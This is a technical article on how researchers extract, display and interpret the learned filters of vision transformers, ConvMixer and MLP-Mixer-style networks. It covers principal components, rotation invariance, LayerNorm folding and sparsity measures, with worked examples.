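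The fits ignore the overall level of the filters on the grounds that the network's bias terms can compensate for it, but they can do so only partly. Adding the same constant to all weights adds a multiple of the local sum of the inputs to the output. That sum varies across the image, while a bias is the same everywhere. Frija-Altarac and Toews count the constant pattern as one of the three main parts of a filter, so the two studies would describe the same filter quite differently.

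### From 3×3 filters to 16×16 patches

Only a few of these results are about filters that multiply the colours of pixels:

| Source | Filters | First layer |
|---|---|---|
| Kihara and colleagues | ResNet-34, first layer | yes, exclusively |
| Leutenegger | small CIFAR-10 network, first layer | yes, exclusively |
| Gavrikov and Keuper | 3×3, all layers | only if it is 3×3 |
| Guth and Ménard | 3×3 to 7×7, all layers | yes, and it differs from the rest |
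| Frija-Altarac and Toews | 3×3, all layers | in VGG16 only, as part of an average |
| Babaiee and colleagues | depthwise, 5×5 and 7×7 | no |
| Lindeberg and colleagues | eight depthwise filters, 7×7 | no |

The depthwise studies unfortunately omit ConvNeXt's first layer, which is also a patch embedding, with 4×4 patches. Babaiee and colleagues left it out because they believed it learns Gabor-like filters, as AlexNet's first layer does. The depthwise filters they studied combine the values of one channel at different positions, so they are better counterparts to the Mixer's token-mixing weights than to its patch embedding.

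Results for 3×3 filters are also hard to transfer because of the filters' size. A 3×3 window can fit one edge or one thin bar, but not a group of stripes that fades out on both sides. Networks with small filters build larger patterns over several layers. With a stride of 1, it takes eight layers of 3×3 filters to cover a region at least 16 pixels wide. A 16×16 patch embedding covers that region in one layer, so each of its filters can contain these larger patterns.

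The measures also change meaning with filter size. The constant pattern and the two gradients are three of the nine cosine patterns in a 3×3 filter, but three of 256 in a 16×16 filter, so the share of a noise filter's energy in them falls from 33% to 1.2%. Each gradient has a wavelength of twice the filter's width, which is 6 pixels for a 3×3 filter and 32 for a 16×16 filter. In a 16-pixel window, a clear Gabor filter with stripes four pixels apart has its energy around the eighth cosine pattern and almost none in the lowest three.

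A fairer comparison selects patterns by their wavelength in pixels instead of their number. In a 16-pixel window, patterns 0 to 5 in each direction have wavelengths of six pixels or more. These make up 36 of the 256 patterns and contain 14% of the energy of noise. The autocorrelation of adjacent weights needs no such conversion if both filters work on images of the same resolution, since adjacent weights multiply adjacent pixels in both. Each filter size still needs its own noise baseline.

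## Extracting and reading the patch-embedding filters of vision transformers

A few lines of code can extract the patch-embedding filters of a vision transformer. Reading them is harder because researchers display them in three different ways, and the same network can look quite different in each. The best-known picture, from the original ViT paper, shows the principal components of the filters rather than the filters themselves.

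### From weight matrix to picture

Let $W=E^\top$ be the embedding matrix turned on its side, so that each row is one filter. Turning the rows into pictures takes three steps:

1. Load the weights. The software library PyTorch stores them as an array of size $D\times3\times P\times P$, while the code that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published stores them as $P\times P\times3\times D$.
2. Reshape each filter into a $P\times P$ square with three colour values per pixel, following the storage order. Confusing the two orders still gives a picture of the right size, but with scrambled pixels and colours.
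3. Convert the weights to colours.

The conversion needs some care, because weights can be negative and colours on a screen can't. A safe rule is

$$\text{colour}=\frac12+\frac{w}{2m}$$

where $m$ is the largest absolute weight. A weight of zero then becomes mid-grey. A common alternative stretches each filter from its lowest weight to its highest. If the weights run from −0.1 to 0.3, zero ends up at a quarter of full brightness, and an area that the filter ignores looks dark. Stretching the three colours separately also makes a faint colour look as strong as a dominant one.

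If each filter has its own $m$, a filter with tiny random weights looks as bold as the strongest filter in the layer. Sharing one $m$ across all filters is more accurate, but it fades the weak ones to grey and hides any pattern they have.

### Raw filters, components and attention filters

Raw filters are simply the rows of $W$. ViT-B/16 has 768 of them.

Principal components are the eigenvectors of the matrix

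$$W^\top W=\sum_{d=1}^{D}w_d\,w_d^\top$$

where $w_d$ is filter $d$ written as a column. Each eigenvector has one entry per pixel and colour, so it can be drawn like a filter. Its eigenvalue is the part of the filters' total energy that it accounts for. Eigenvectors have no natural sign, so light and dark are interchangeable in these pictures. Papers usually show only the first 16 to 28 components.

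The remaining display follows the filters into the first attention layer. Each attention head, one of several units working in parallel, computes a query, a key and a value from every token. The match between one patch's query and another patch's key determines how much the first patch draws on the second, and the value is what it receives. These vectors are linear functions of the token apart from the LayerNorm in between, so each number in them also has a filter over the pixels of the patch. For the queries of one head, the filters are the rows of

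$$F_Q=U_Q^\top\,\mathrm{Diag}(\gamma)\,M\,W,\qquad M=I-\tfrac1D\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$$

Here $U_Q$ contains the head's query weights, $M$ subtracts the mean of the token's numbers, and $\gamma$ contains LayerNorm's learned scaling factors. LayerNorm also divides each token by its standard deviation, but this is a single number per patch, so it affects only the strength of the response. Replacing the query weights with the key or value weights gives the key and value filters. The Base model has 12 heads, each with 64 numbers per query, key and value, which gives 768 filters of each kind.

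### An example with two pixels

Consider patches of only two pixels and an embedding with two filters, $w_1=(1,2)$ and $w_2=(2,1)$. Then

$$W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $(1,1)$ gives $(9,9)$, and multiplying it by $(1,-1)$ gives $(1,-1)$. These two patterns are therefore the components, with eigenvalues 9 and 1.

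The component $(1,1)$ is a uniform patch and $(1,-1)$ is an edge, but the network has neither as a filter. Each of its two filters adds the brightness of the two pixels, counting one pixel twice, so neither has a negative weight. Someone who saw only the components might wrongly conclude that the network has an edge detector. The uniform patch is close to the real filters, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to each, but the edge's similarity to each is only 0.32, ignoring the sign.

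Many programs subtract the average filter before computing components. Here the average is $(1.5,1.5)$, which leaves $(-0.5,0.5)$ and $(0.5,-0.5)$. The uniform patch disappears, and the edge is the only component left. A default setting can therefore change which components appear, so a paper should state whether it centred the filters.

### Rotating the token axes

A token is a list of $D$ numbers, but the network does not have to use those particular $D$ axes. Let $R$ be a rotation, meaning a matrix with $R^\top R=I$. Replacing $W$ with $RW$ turns every filter into a mixture of the old ones. A rotation by 45 degrees in the two-pixel example gives

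$$RW=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The raw filters are now a uniform patch and an edge. The components have not changed, because

$$(RW)^\top(RW)=W^\top R^\top R\,W=W^\top W$$

The rest of a vision transformer can compensate for such a rotation almost completely. Every layer that reads tokens applies $R^\top$ before its own weights, every layer that adds to the tokens applies $R$ to its output, and the position vectors rotate as well. The attention layers then compute the same queries, keys and values as before, and the classification stays the same.

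AlexNet's filters cannot be rotated in this way without changing what the network computes, because its rectifier acts on each filter's output separately, and setting negative values to zero before a rotation has a different effect from doing so afterwards. The same is true of the MLP-Mixer, whose token-mixing MLP applies a nonlinear function to each channel separately. The individual filter is therefore a meaningful unit in those networks, whereas two vision transformers can compute the same function with entirely different raw filters.

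In a vision transformer, LayerNorm is the obstacle to rotating the token vectors freely. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all of a token's numbers are equal, so an arbitrary rotation of LayerNorm's input does not simply rotate its output. The learned factors $\gamma$ also scale individual axes.

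*GLF-Q* (2026), a paper on running vision transformers with low-precision numbers, describes an exact solution to both problems. It moves the mean subtraction into the patch embedding and every later layer that adds to the tokens, and it moves $\gamma$ into the weights of the layers that read the tokens. This reduces LayerNorm to RMSNorm, which only divides a token by its root mean square. Rotating a token does not change its root mean square, so the rewritten network can absorb any rotation exactly.

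Once $\gamma$ is folded into the next weights, a ViT can absorb any rotation that leaves the all-equal direction unchanged, even without replacing LayerNorm. For the Base model, this allows any rotation of the other 767 dimensions.

The average filter is best removed before computing components, because it has no effect on the network's output. Every layer of ViT, including the classifier, receives the tokens through a LayerNorm, which would subtract any pattern added equally to all 768 filters. This centring has to be done in the trained axes, before any rotation. In the two-pixel example, rotating first and centring afterwards leaves $(1,2)$ as the only component instead of $(1,-1)$.

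Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their models with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's update according to the size of its recent gradients. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that reordering the axes or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, but rotating them does, because squaring each gradient separately and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first and then squaring.

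Without LayerNorm, plain gradient descent from Gaussian random weights would be equally likely to produce a set of filters or any rotation of that set in the embedding space. If particular patterns line up with particular axes of that space, Adam or LayerNorm must be responsible.

Singh tested this with a small transformer that learned addition modulo 47. Two copies started out computing the same function, but one had its query and key weights rotated inside each head. With plain gradient descent, the copies stayed equivalent up to rounding error. With Adam, they diverged from the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. Adam had therefore led the copies to different solutions, not just the same solution on different axes. The experiment concerned attention heads and arithmetic, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in a patch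 embedding.

An experiment on a real vision transformer is consistent with this. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) trained a ViT-S on ImageNet with Adam running in randomly rotated coordinates. Rotating all of the network's weights together slowed training by 96%. Mixing only the weights that lead to the same output did no significant harm, but mixing those that come from the same input did. Rotating the token axes mixes a patch embedding's weights in this second way, since it mixes the weights that connect one pixel to different outputs. However, Maes and colleagues rotated weights throughout the network and measured training speed, not the appearance of the filters.

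Indirect evidence also suggests that the trained axes differ from random ones. When *GLF-Q* quantizes ViT-B to 3 bits, rotations of this kind raise its ImageNet accuracy from 73.6% to 78.2% by spreading unusually large values over many axes. If the trained axes were like random ones, a random rotation should not change the accuracy.

Raw filters thus reflect the optimiser's axes as well as the function that the network computes, which makes single filters hard to interpret. In *Vision Transformer Visualization*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) multiplied 16×16 filters from a pretrained ViT with each patch of an image, pixel by pixel, and displayed the products. They found that filter 714 brings out elephants and fish and filter 732 dogs and cats, and concluded that such large filters can respond to object types. But a different choice of axes would give a network with the same output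 and different filters. The display is also misleading because a pixel-by-pixel product keeps the image visible wherever the weights aren't close to zero, so an elephant can show up under almost any filter. The network receives only the sum over each patch, and a single weighted sum of 256 pixels cannot identify an animal that covers dozens of patches.

**Rotations inside a head.** The attention filters depend on the choice of axes inside each head but not on the token axes, because the $R^\top$ in the query weights cancels the $R$ in the embedding. A head uses its queries and keys only through their inner products, so rotating both by the same matrix leaves the attention unchanged. The values can also be rotated if the head's output weights undo the rotation. *GLF-Q* uses both rotations, and neither requires changing LayerNorm.

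| Display | Pictures for ViT-B/16 | Token axes rotated | Axes inside one head rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw filters | 768 | all change | no change |
| Principal components, average filter removed beforehand | up to 767 | no change | no change |
| Query, key and value filters | 768 of each | no change | that head's filters change |

### Why the components look like sinusoids

Principal components are the most stable of the three displays, but they reveal little about the shape of the filters. The principal components of photographs help explain why.

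In photographs, the covariance between two pixels depends mainly on the offset between them and not on where they are. For a strip of $n$ pixels, the covariance of pixels $p$ and $q$ is then some function $c(p-q)$. Suppose also that the strip is a ring, with its last pixel next to its first. Multiplying the covariance matrix by a wave with a whole number of cycles around the ring gives

$$\sum_q c(p-q)\,e^{i\omega q}=\Big(\sum_r c(r)\,e^{-i\omega r}\Big)e^{i\omega p}$$

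The result is the same wave multiplied by the number in brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector and that number is its eigenvalue. The real and imaginary parts are a cosine and a sine with the same eigenvalue. In two dimensions, the same calculation gives striped gratings at various angles. The eigenvalues measure how much of each wave the photographs contain. Since coarse variation is much stronger than fine detail in photographs, the components run from coarse to fine.

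In his errata to the textbook *Natural Image Statistics* (Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer, 2009), Hyvärinen (2014) notes that its theory is exact only for infinitely large or cyclic images, and that border effects make it approximate for other images, which include real patches. In a small patch, the components look more like discrete cosine transform patterns than perfect waves.

The components of the filters have a similar form, for a related reason. The patch grid cuts photographs at arbitrary places, so an edge is about as likely to fall on the left side of a patch as on the right, and a filter is about as useful as a shifted copy of it. If the filters as a group have similar statistics at every position in the patch, the entries of $W^\top W$ again depend mainly on the offset between pixels, and its eigenvectors are close to sinusoids whatever the individual filters look like.

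Two small networks on a ring of eight pixels illustrate this. One has eight edge detectors, $(1,-1,0,0,0,0,0,0)$ and its shifted copies, and the other has eight small blobs, $(1,1,0,0,0,0,0,0)$ and its shifted copies. Both have the same waves as components, but the eigenvalue for a wave of frequency $\omega$ is $2-2\cos\omega$ in the edge network and $2+2\cos\omega$ in the blob network. The strongest component is therefore alternating light and dark pixels in the edge network and a uniform patch in the blob network.

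The order of the components shows how the filters' energy is distributed over coarse and fine patterns. The components' shapes show very little about the filters, since every filter in the example is two pixels wide but every component covers all eight pixels.

Sinusoid-like components are therefore compatible with Gabor-like filters but are not evidence of them, because the components lose the envelope that distinguishes a Gabor filter from a plain wave. Vision scientists know the same limitation from work on photographs. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) explain in *Natural Image Coding in V1* that independent component analysis, which uses more than the correlations between pairs of pixels, produces oriented filters like those of the visual cortex, while principal component analysis does not.

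### The component pictures

The figure in the original ViT paper shows ViT-L/32, not the more widely used ViT-B/16. Its caption calls the 28 patterns filters, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe them in the text as the top principal components. They write that the components resemble plausible basis functions for a low-dimensional description of the fine structure in a patch.

That description fits ViT-L/32, whose embedding compresses each patch, but not ViT-B/16, whose embedding is complete. The figure shows fewer than 3% of ViT-L/32's possible components. These are the strongest ones, and they are smooth and orderly, which random weights would not produce. However, filters that look like blobs, Gabor functions or smooth noise could all produce such components.

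Karim and Wildes based their comparison with AlexNet on these 28 components. The ViT patterns appeared to extend more widely than AlexNet's kernels. Besides the difference in patch size, a possible reason is that components tend to fill the whole window even if every filter is small, as in the ring example.

Karim and Wildes also observed that the ViT patterns go beyond a single orientation, and took this as a sign that transformers associate data in more complicated ways. Components produce this effect too. Gratings that lean left and right at the same angle usually have similar eigenvalues, and in that case any mixture of the two is about as good a component as either one. An equal mixture looks like a checkerboard:

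$$\cos(ax+by)+\cos(ax-by)=2\cos(ax)\cos(by)$$

Neither observation shows that individual ViT filters are wider or more complicated than convolutional ones.

*Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021) has a more useful figure, which shows randomly selected raw filters in one row and the first 28 components in another. It compares a standard ViT with models that describe each patch partly by a discrete code and partly by an ordinary pixel embedding. Pixel embeddings with more outputs had filters that picked up more fine detail. The best-performing model's pixel embedding had only 32 outputs.

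This is expected if training uses a small number of outputs for the coarse patterns first, since those carry most of the variation in photographs. It also means a lack of fine stripes can simply reflect a narrow embedding. In these models, however, the discrete code could have supplied some of the missing information.

### The attention filters of DeiT

In *LeViT* (2021), Graham, El-Nouby and colleagues published the main example of filters multiplied into the attention weights. They showed 12 of the 64 filters in each head of the Base model of DeiT, a family of vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone. They consider these multiplied filters a more direct representation than principal components.

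The heads had specialised, some in coarse colour patterns and others in fine grey ones. Graham and colleagues describe the patterns as similar to Gabor filters and typical of convolutional networks, although the model learned them without overlapping convolution windows. They attribute the patterns' smoothness to data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images.

The query and key filters looked very much alike. Graham and colleagues attribute this similarity to the multiplication of queries and keys in attention. A head's attention score is the sum of each query number multiplied by the key number with the same index. During training, the gradient of each query filter therefore depends on the matching key filter, and vice versa.

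The specialisation of heads is a more robust finding than the resemblance to Gabor filters. A rotation within a head mixes only that head's filters, and any mixture of coarse colour patterns is still a coarse colour pattern. But a mixture of Gabor filters with different positions and orientations is generally not a Gabor filter. The resemblance was also judged by eye, without a comparison with smooth random filters, which can look similar if their detail is limited to a narrow range of scales.

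The display also shows only part of what the embedding does. Each layer in ViT adds its result to the tokens instead of replacing them, so the original filter outputs remain available to all later layers. A pattern missing from the first layer's queries, keys and values could still matter in later layers.

### Raw filters in ConvMixer

*Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) gives the clearest description of Gabor-like raw filters in a patch embedding. It introduced ConvMixer, a convolutional relative of these networks that divides the image into patches as ViT does but then mixes them with ordinary convolutions. The paper shows the complete embedding weights for patches 14 and 7 pixels wide. Some filters are Gabor-like, some are colourful blobs or rough edge detectors, and some look essentially like noise. The paper suggests that the noisy filters might call for more regularisation, longer training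 or more data, and warns against reading too much into the pictures.

ConvMixer applies a nonlinear function directly to the output of each embedding filter. This fixes its axes, as in AlexNet, so its raw filters can be read one by one. ConvMixer shows that Gabor-like filters can form without overlapping windows in the first layer, but this doesn't establish that a vision transformer learns them, because ConvMixer's later layers are convolutional and its nonlinear function gives each filter a separate role.

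### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Few studies have yet measured ViT embeddings numerically, and much of the recent work again relies on inspecting components. In *Quick ViTs*, for example, Nordström and colleagues (2025) displayed the first 16 components for several models and found that they differed visibly between training methods.

The most detailed measurements are in an appendix to *ResVision* (2026), the AllSpark Team's paper on how vision-language models lose fine detail. The appendix examines Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose vision transformer turns each 16×16 colour patch into 1,152 outputs. This embedding is overcomplete because each patch has only 768 inputs.

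One measurement concerns how evenly the filters' energy is spread over the components. The participation ratio expresses this as an effective number of components:

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$. It equals the number of components if all are equally strong and 1 if a single one dominates. The AllSpark Team also counted how many components hold 90% of the energy. The table adds the ratio expected for random Gaussian weights in a matrix of the same size, which is approximately $n/(1+n/D)$ for $n$ inputs and $D$ outputs.

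| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next embedding | Inputs | Components with 90% of the energy | Participation ratio | Same ratio for random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness only | 256 | 189 | 158 | about 209 |
| All three colours | 768 | 229 | 194 | about 461 |

For brightness, the embedding is fairly close to random weights. It spreads its energy over most of the possible patterns, including fine ones, so a picture of the first 28 components would leave out a large part of it. Going from brightness to full colour triples the number of inputs but raises the effective number of components by only about a quarter, so the embedding must respond mostly to brightness and to comparatively few colour patterns. This fits the coarse colour and fine grey patterns that Graham and colleagues saw in DeiT, although the eigenvalues alone don't show which colour patterns are coarse.

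To test how much detail survives the embedding, the team also trained a linear decoder to reconstruct regions of 32×32 pixels from the embedding's outputs for the four patches in each region. In unseen regions, the reconstruction captured 98.5% of the energy at a wavelength of 8 pixels and 92.2% at 4 pixels. An overcomplete embedding can in principle preserve everything, so the loss at 4 pixels may partly come from the decoder, which had only 2,560 regions to learn from. The complete vision encoder preserved only 13.7% at 8 pixels, so this model loses most fine detail after the first layer.

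A further test reversed the light and dark stripes of a grating and compared the embedding's responses before and after by cosine distance, which is 0 for identical directions and 2 for opposite ones. The distance was 1.13 for stripes that repeat every 32 pixels, 1.42 for 16 pixels and 1.63 for 8 pixels. In a linear embedding, the reversal flips the sign of the response to the stripes but leaves the response to average brightness unchanged. If these two parts are orthogonal, the stripes account for about 57% of the squared response at 32 pixels and 82% at 8 pixels. The embedding thus responds more strongly to the finer of these stripes, relative to its response to average brightness.

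These results describe which patterns the filters respond to as a group. Apart from the effect of constant offsets, rotating the token axes would not change the results, so they cannot distinguish Gabor filters from other filters with the same energy at each scale. The AllSpark Team did not fit Gabor functions to individual filters. Fitting them to both the attention filters and the raw ones, with smooth random filters as a control, would be a more direct test.

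## Reading the token-mixing weights of MLP-Mixer, ResMLP and gMLP

MLP-Mixer, ResMLP and gMLP have fixed weights between patches, which researchers can draw on the patch grid. In the published pictures, many of Mixer's patterns span the whole image, while those of ResMLP and gMLP are small and local. Part of this difference arises because the pictures show different kinds of weights.

*Interpolated-MLPs* (2024) lists three sources of inductive bias for MLP-Mixer. None of them favours connections between neighbouring patches, so if the trained weights are local, the network has learned that locality from the images.

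### Drawing a hidden unit

Each of the 384 hidden units in a Mixer-B/16 token-mixing layer has 196 weights, one per patch, which can be drawn as a 14×14 picture. The published code numbers the patches row by row from the top left corner, so the first 14 weights form the top row of the picture and each following group of 14 forms the next row down. The code stores the weight matrix as 196×384, with the inputs first, so each unit's weights are a column. For Mixer-B/32 the picture is 7×7, because 49 larger patches cover the same image.

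It's best to take the weights from a model at its original training resolution. To fine-tune a Mixer on images twice as wide and high, Tolstikhin and colleagues divide the image into quarters and start with four copies of every hidden unit, each with nonzero weights in only one quarter. A unit from the fine-tuned model can therefore look specialized for one region because it was initialized that way.

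### The effective pixel filter

In the first layer, a hidden unit acts on each channel as an image-sized filter made of scaled copies of that channel's embedding filter. This follows from writing out both steps. Let $x_{p,q}$ be colour value $q$ of patch $p$, with $q$ running from 1 to 768, and let $e_{c,q}$ be the weights of the embedding filter for channel $c$. The embedding gives

$$X_{p,c}=\sum_q e_{c,q}\,x_{p,q}$$

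Hidden unit $h$ adds up this channel over all patches with its own weights $w_{h,p}$:

$$\sum_p w_{h,p}\,X_{p,c}=\sum_p\sum_q \big(w_{h,p}\,e_{c,q}\big)\,x_{p,q}$$

The product in brackets is the filter's weight for one colour value of one pixel. The filter has 150,528 weights, but 196 + 768 = 964 numbers determine all of them. Pairing each of the 384 units with each of the 768 channels gives 294,912 such filters.

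The meaning of token-mixing weights depends heavily on the patch embedding. Suppose a strip of four pixels is divided into two patches, and a hidden unit has the weights $(1,-1)$ on those patches, which look like an edge detector.

- With the embedding filter $(1,1)$, the effective filter is $(1,1,-1,-1)$. This does detect an edge between the patches.
- With the embedding filter $(1,-1)$, the effective filter is $(1,-1,-1,1)$. Its response to the edge $(1,1,0,0)$ is zero.

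The same happens at full size. If a unit's weights change sign every two patches, its stripes repeat every 64 pixels. On a channel with a uniform embedding filter, the unit responds to broad stripes with that spacing. On a channel whose embedding filter has stripes 8 pixels apart, the effective filter has stripes 8 pixels apart throughout, but their light and dark parts swap places every 32 pixels, and it hardly responds to the broad stripes.

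LayerNorm changes this filter in the same way as a vision transformer's attention filters, by subtracting the average embedding filter and rescaling the result. The rescaling includes dividing by the standard deviation of each patch's token, so a patch with faint detail can influence the unit as much as one with strong contrast.

This calculation works only for the first layer. That layer's channel mixing combines the channels through a nonlinear function, so from the second layer on, channel $c$ no longer corresponds to a single embedding filter.

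Hayase and Karakida (2023), in *Understanding MLP-Mixer as a Wide and Sparse MLP*, write the token-mixing step in a form that covers all channels at once. They stack the columns of the table $X$ into one long vector, written $\mathrm{vec}(X)$, and use the identity

$$\mathrm{vec}(WX)=(I_C\otimes W)\,\mathrm{vec}(X)$$

The matrix $I_C\otimes W$ has $C$ copies of $W$ along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Token mixing is therefore an ordinary fully connected layer in which only one in every $C$ weights can be nonzero (one in 768 for Mixer-B/16). Hayase and Karakida argue that this sparseness is a main reason for the Mixer's good performance. The sparseness comes from the architecture and is the same for any $W$, including a random one, so it is unrelated to whether the weights in $W$ are local.

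### Mixer's first three layers

Tolstikhin and colleagues plotted the weights of hidden units in the first three token-mixing MLPs of a Mixer-B/16 trained on JFT-300M. Some units cover the entire image and others only a region of it. Many have a partner with a similar pattern and opposite signs. The researchers could not identify a clear structure in deeper layers. They add that the patterns depend on the training settings and the training images.

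In *Supplementary Materials for MLP-Mixer*, Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues show all 384 units from each of the first two layers. They sorted the units with a heuristic meant to put coarse patterns first, and placed each unit next to the one closest to its inverse. Hidden units have no natural order, so the progression from coarse to fine comes partly from the sorting.

The pairs also need a baseline, like the random filters that Shang and colleagues used for AlexNet. With 383 candidates, even a random unit has a somewhat opposite partner. The cosine similarity of the most opposite partner is around −0.2 for independent Gaussian weights and around −0.6 for smooth random patterns with only about 20 degrees of freedom. Tolstikhin and colleagues show the pairs without giving similarities, so it is unclear how many come close to −1.

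There is a good reason to expect pairs in Mixer, however. The function after each hidden unit is $\mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since $\Phi(z)+\Phi(-z)=1$,

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z)-\mathrm{GELU}(-z)=z$$

A single unit mostly suppresses negative values. But two units with opposite input weights and opposite output weights in $W_2$ together pass on the full signal without distortion. This applies Shang and colleagues' argument about rectifiers to patches instead of pixels. By this argument, ResMLP and gMLP should not have such pairs, because they have no activation function directly after the weighted sum over patches.

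### ResMLP's rows

ResMLP appeared within days of MLP-Mixer. Touvron, Bojanowski and Caron (2021), in *ResMLP*, replaced the two matrices and the GELU of token mixing with a single square matrix $A$ of 196×196 weights. They also replaced LayerNorm with a learned scale and shift for each channel. Leaving out the constants, patch $i$ changes as follows:

$$Z_{i,c}=X_{i,c}+s_c\sum_j A_{i,j}\,X_{j,c}$$

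Here $s_c$ combines the learned scales for channel $c$. All channels share the matrix $A$, but $s_c$ scales it differently for each channel and can reverse its sign. Row $i$ of $A$, drawn on the 14×14 grid, shows how much output patch $i$ receives from each input patch. Touvron and colleagues list the ability to draw such pictures as one advantage of a linear layer.

Their main figure shows ResMLP-S24, a model with 24 layers and 384 channels trained on ImageNet. They found three kinds of pattern:

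- In early layers, the large weights of each row lie in a small area, and the rows look like shifted versions of one another.
- In many layers, the large weights also extend along the horizontal and vertical axes. Layer 7 is the example they give.
- In the last seven layers, each row has a spike at the output patch itself and a diffuse response across the others.

The 12-layer model has similar patterns. *Patches Are All You Need?* also compares ResMLP's early layers to convolutions with small kernels and notes that the matrix's structure does not require this resemblance.

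The figure shows only the rows for the image's 36 central patches. These are at least four patches from every edge, so a local pattern up to nine patches wide fits within the image. The figure doesn't show rows near the border, where a convolution would lose part of its window and ResMLP could learn a different pattern.

The pictures also leave out the signs of the weights. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?*, a survey that reprints some of the pictures, that black stands for zero and brightness for the absolute value. The pictures of the last seven layers therefore don't show whether the spike and the diffuse response have the same sign, in which case the layer blends a patch with the rest of the image, or opposite signs, in which case it measures how the patch differs from the rest.

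### How sparse the weights are

To put a number on these impressions, Touvron and colleagues measured the share of weights whose absolute value is below 5% of the largest in the matrix:

$$\frac{1}{196^2}\,\#\Big\{(i,j):\ |A_{i,j}|<0.05\,\max_{k,l}|A_{k,l}|\Big\}$$

The sparsity measure counts weights below a threshold because no trained weight is exactly zero. The threshold has nearly the same effect as storing weights with 4 bits, which would round values below 6.25% of the maximum to zero. By this measure, the patch-mixing matrices are clearly sparser than the two matrices of the channel MLP. A 12-layer model trained without labels had a less sparse patch-mixing matrix than the supervised one, but it also trained for 300 epochs instead of 400.

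Even a matrix of Gaussian noise contains some small weights. If it is 196×196, its largest weight is typically about 4.3 standard deviations from zero, and about 17% of its weights are smaller than 5% of that. In noise matrices as large as those of the channel MLP, about 19% are. The difference in size would therefore make the patch matrices look slightly less sparse, so it can't explain why they are sparser.

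The dependence on the largest weight is a bigger problem. Suppose a row has a spike of 1 at its own patch and a weight of 0.02 at each of the other 195 patches. The 195 small weights are all below the threshold, so the row counts as 99.5% sparse. But if all patches have the same value, the small weights together contribute 195 × 0.02 = 3.9, almost four times as much as the spike. A high sparsity score for the last seven layers of ResMLP-S24 may therefore mean only that the spike is large, and rounding the small weights to zero could change the output considerably.

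Sparsity is also different from locality, because moving a row's weights to random positions leaves the sparsity score unchanged. A simple measure of locality is the share of a row's energy that lies in the 3×3 block of patches around the output patch. For noise, this share is 9/196, or 4.6%, at positions away from the border.

### gMLP and its language models

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Pay Attention to MLPs*, use the weights between patches in another way. Their network, gMLP, first mixes the channels of each patch and applies a GELU. It then splits the channels into two halves, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and computes

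$$Z_1\odot(WZ_2+b)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $W$ is again a 196×196 matrix shared by all channels. Row $i$ of $W$ belongs to output patch $i$, as in ResMLP. But the weighted sum is not added to the patch. It acts as a volume control for the values in $Z_1$. There is also no simple effective pixel filter, even in the first layer, because $Z_2$ has already passed through the GELU.

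Training starts with $W$ close to zero and $b$ equal to one, so at first almost no information passes between patches. Because $W$ starts this small, few of the weights visible in the pictures can be left over from random initialization.

Liu, Dai and colleagues plotted the rows for selected patches in gMLP-B, a 30-layer model trained on ImageNet. The weights were local, and rows from the same layer had the same pattern in different positions. They concluded that each matrix in effect performs a convolution with an irregularly shaped kernel learned from the data. As with ResMLP, they judged this by eye from a selection of rows.

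Liu, Dai and colleagues also trained gMLP to fill in missing words in text. In these language models, the matrices were always close to Toeplitz matrices, in which all weights along a diagonal are equal. Each row is therefore a shifted copy of the others, as a convolution over a sequence requires. The rows were smooth, and some had their weight on earlier words, some on later words and some on both sides.

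Liu, Dai and colleagues then built this shift structure into their language models. For a sequence of 128 tokens, it reduces a matrix from 16,384 weights to 255, and the quality of the models did not change. They explain that moving a passage to a different position in the sequence doesn't change which word is missing. This argument is weaker for photographs, where the sky is usually at the top and the main object is often near the centre, so shift structure in the language models is not strong evidence for the same structure in image models.

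*gSwin* (2022), which applies gMLP's gating inside small windows, blurs this distinction. It describes gMLP's weights as "almost-sparse Gabor-like patterns" and says that gMLP acquires shift structure automatically, but for the second claim it cites a figure of the language models' matrices. "Gabor-like" also goes further than the description by Liu, Dai and colleagues, who mention locality and irregular shapes but no stripes.

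A trained matrix that mixes positions is not always local. *RepMLPNet* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2021) plots the weights for one output position in a late layer of a network trained on ImageNet. The weights near that position were no larger than the rest. However, small convolutions ran in parallel with the matrix during training and could already mix neighbouring positions, so there was little need for the matrix to do so. Merging the convolutions into the matrix made the weights around the output position stand out. How local a matrix looks therefore depends on what else connects the same positions.

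### Why Mixer and ResMLP look different

Liu, Li and colleagues placed the Mixer and ResMLP pictures side by side. They found the weights "vastly different" although the architectures are very similar, and asked whether such networks learn generic visual features at all. But the pictures show different things:

| | Mixer-B/16 | ResMLP-S24 | gMLP-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix in the pictures | $W_1$, 384×196 | $A$, 196×196 | $W$, 196×196 |
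| Each picture belongs to | a hidden unit | an output patch | an output patch |
| Next step after the weighted sum | GELU, then $W_2$ | scaling, then addition to the patch | multiplication with other channels |

Each row of $A$ corresponds to a place in the image, so we can ask whether its weights are concentrated near that place. A Mixer hidden unit combines values from all patches, and $W_2$ distributes the result back to all patches, so the unit has no corresponding place in the image. Pictures of $W_1$ show only the first of these two steps.

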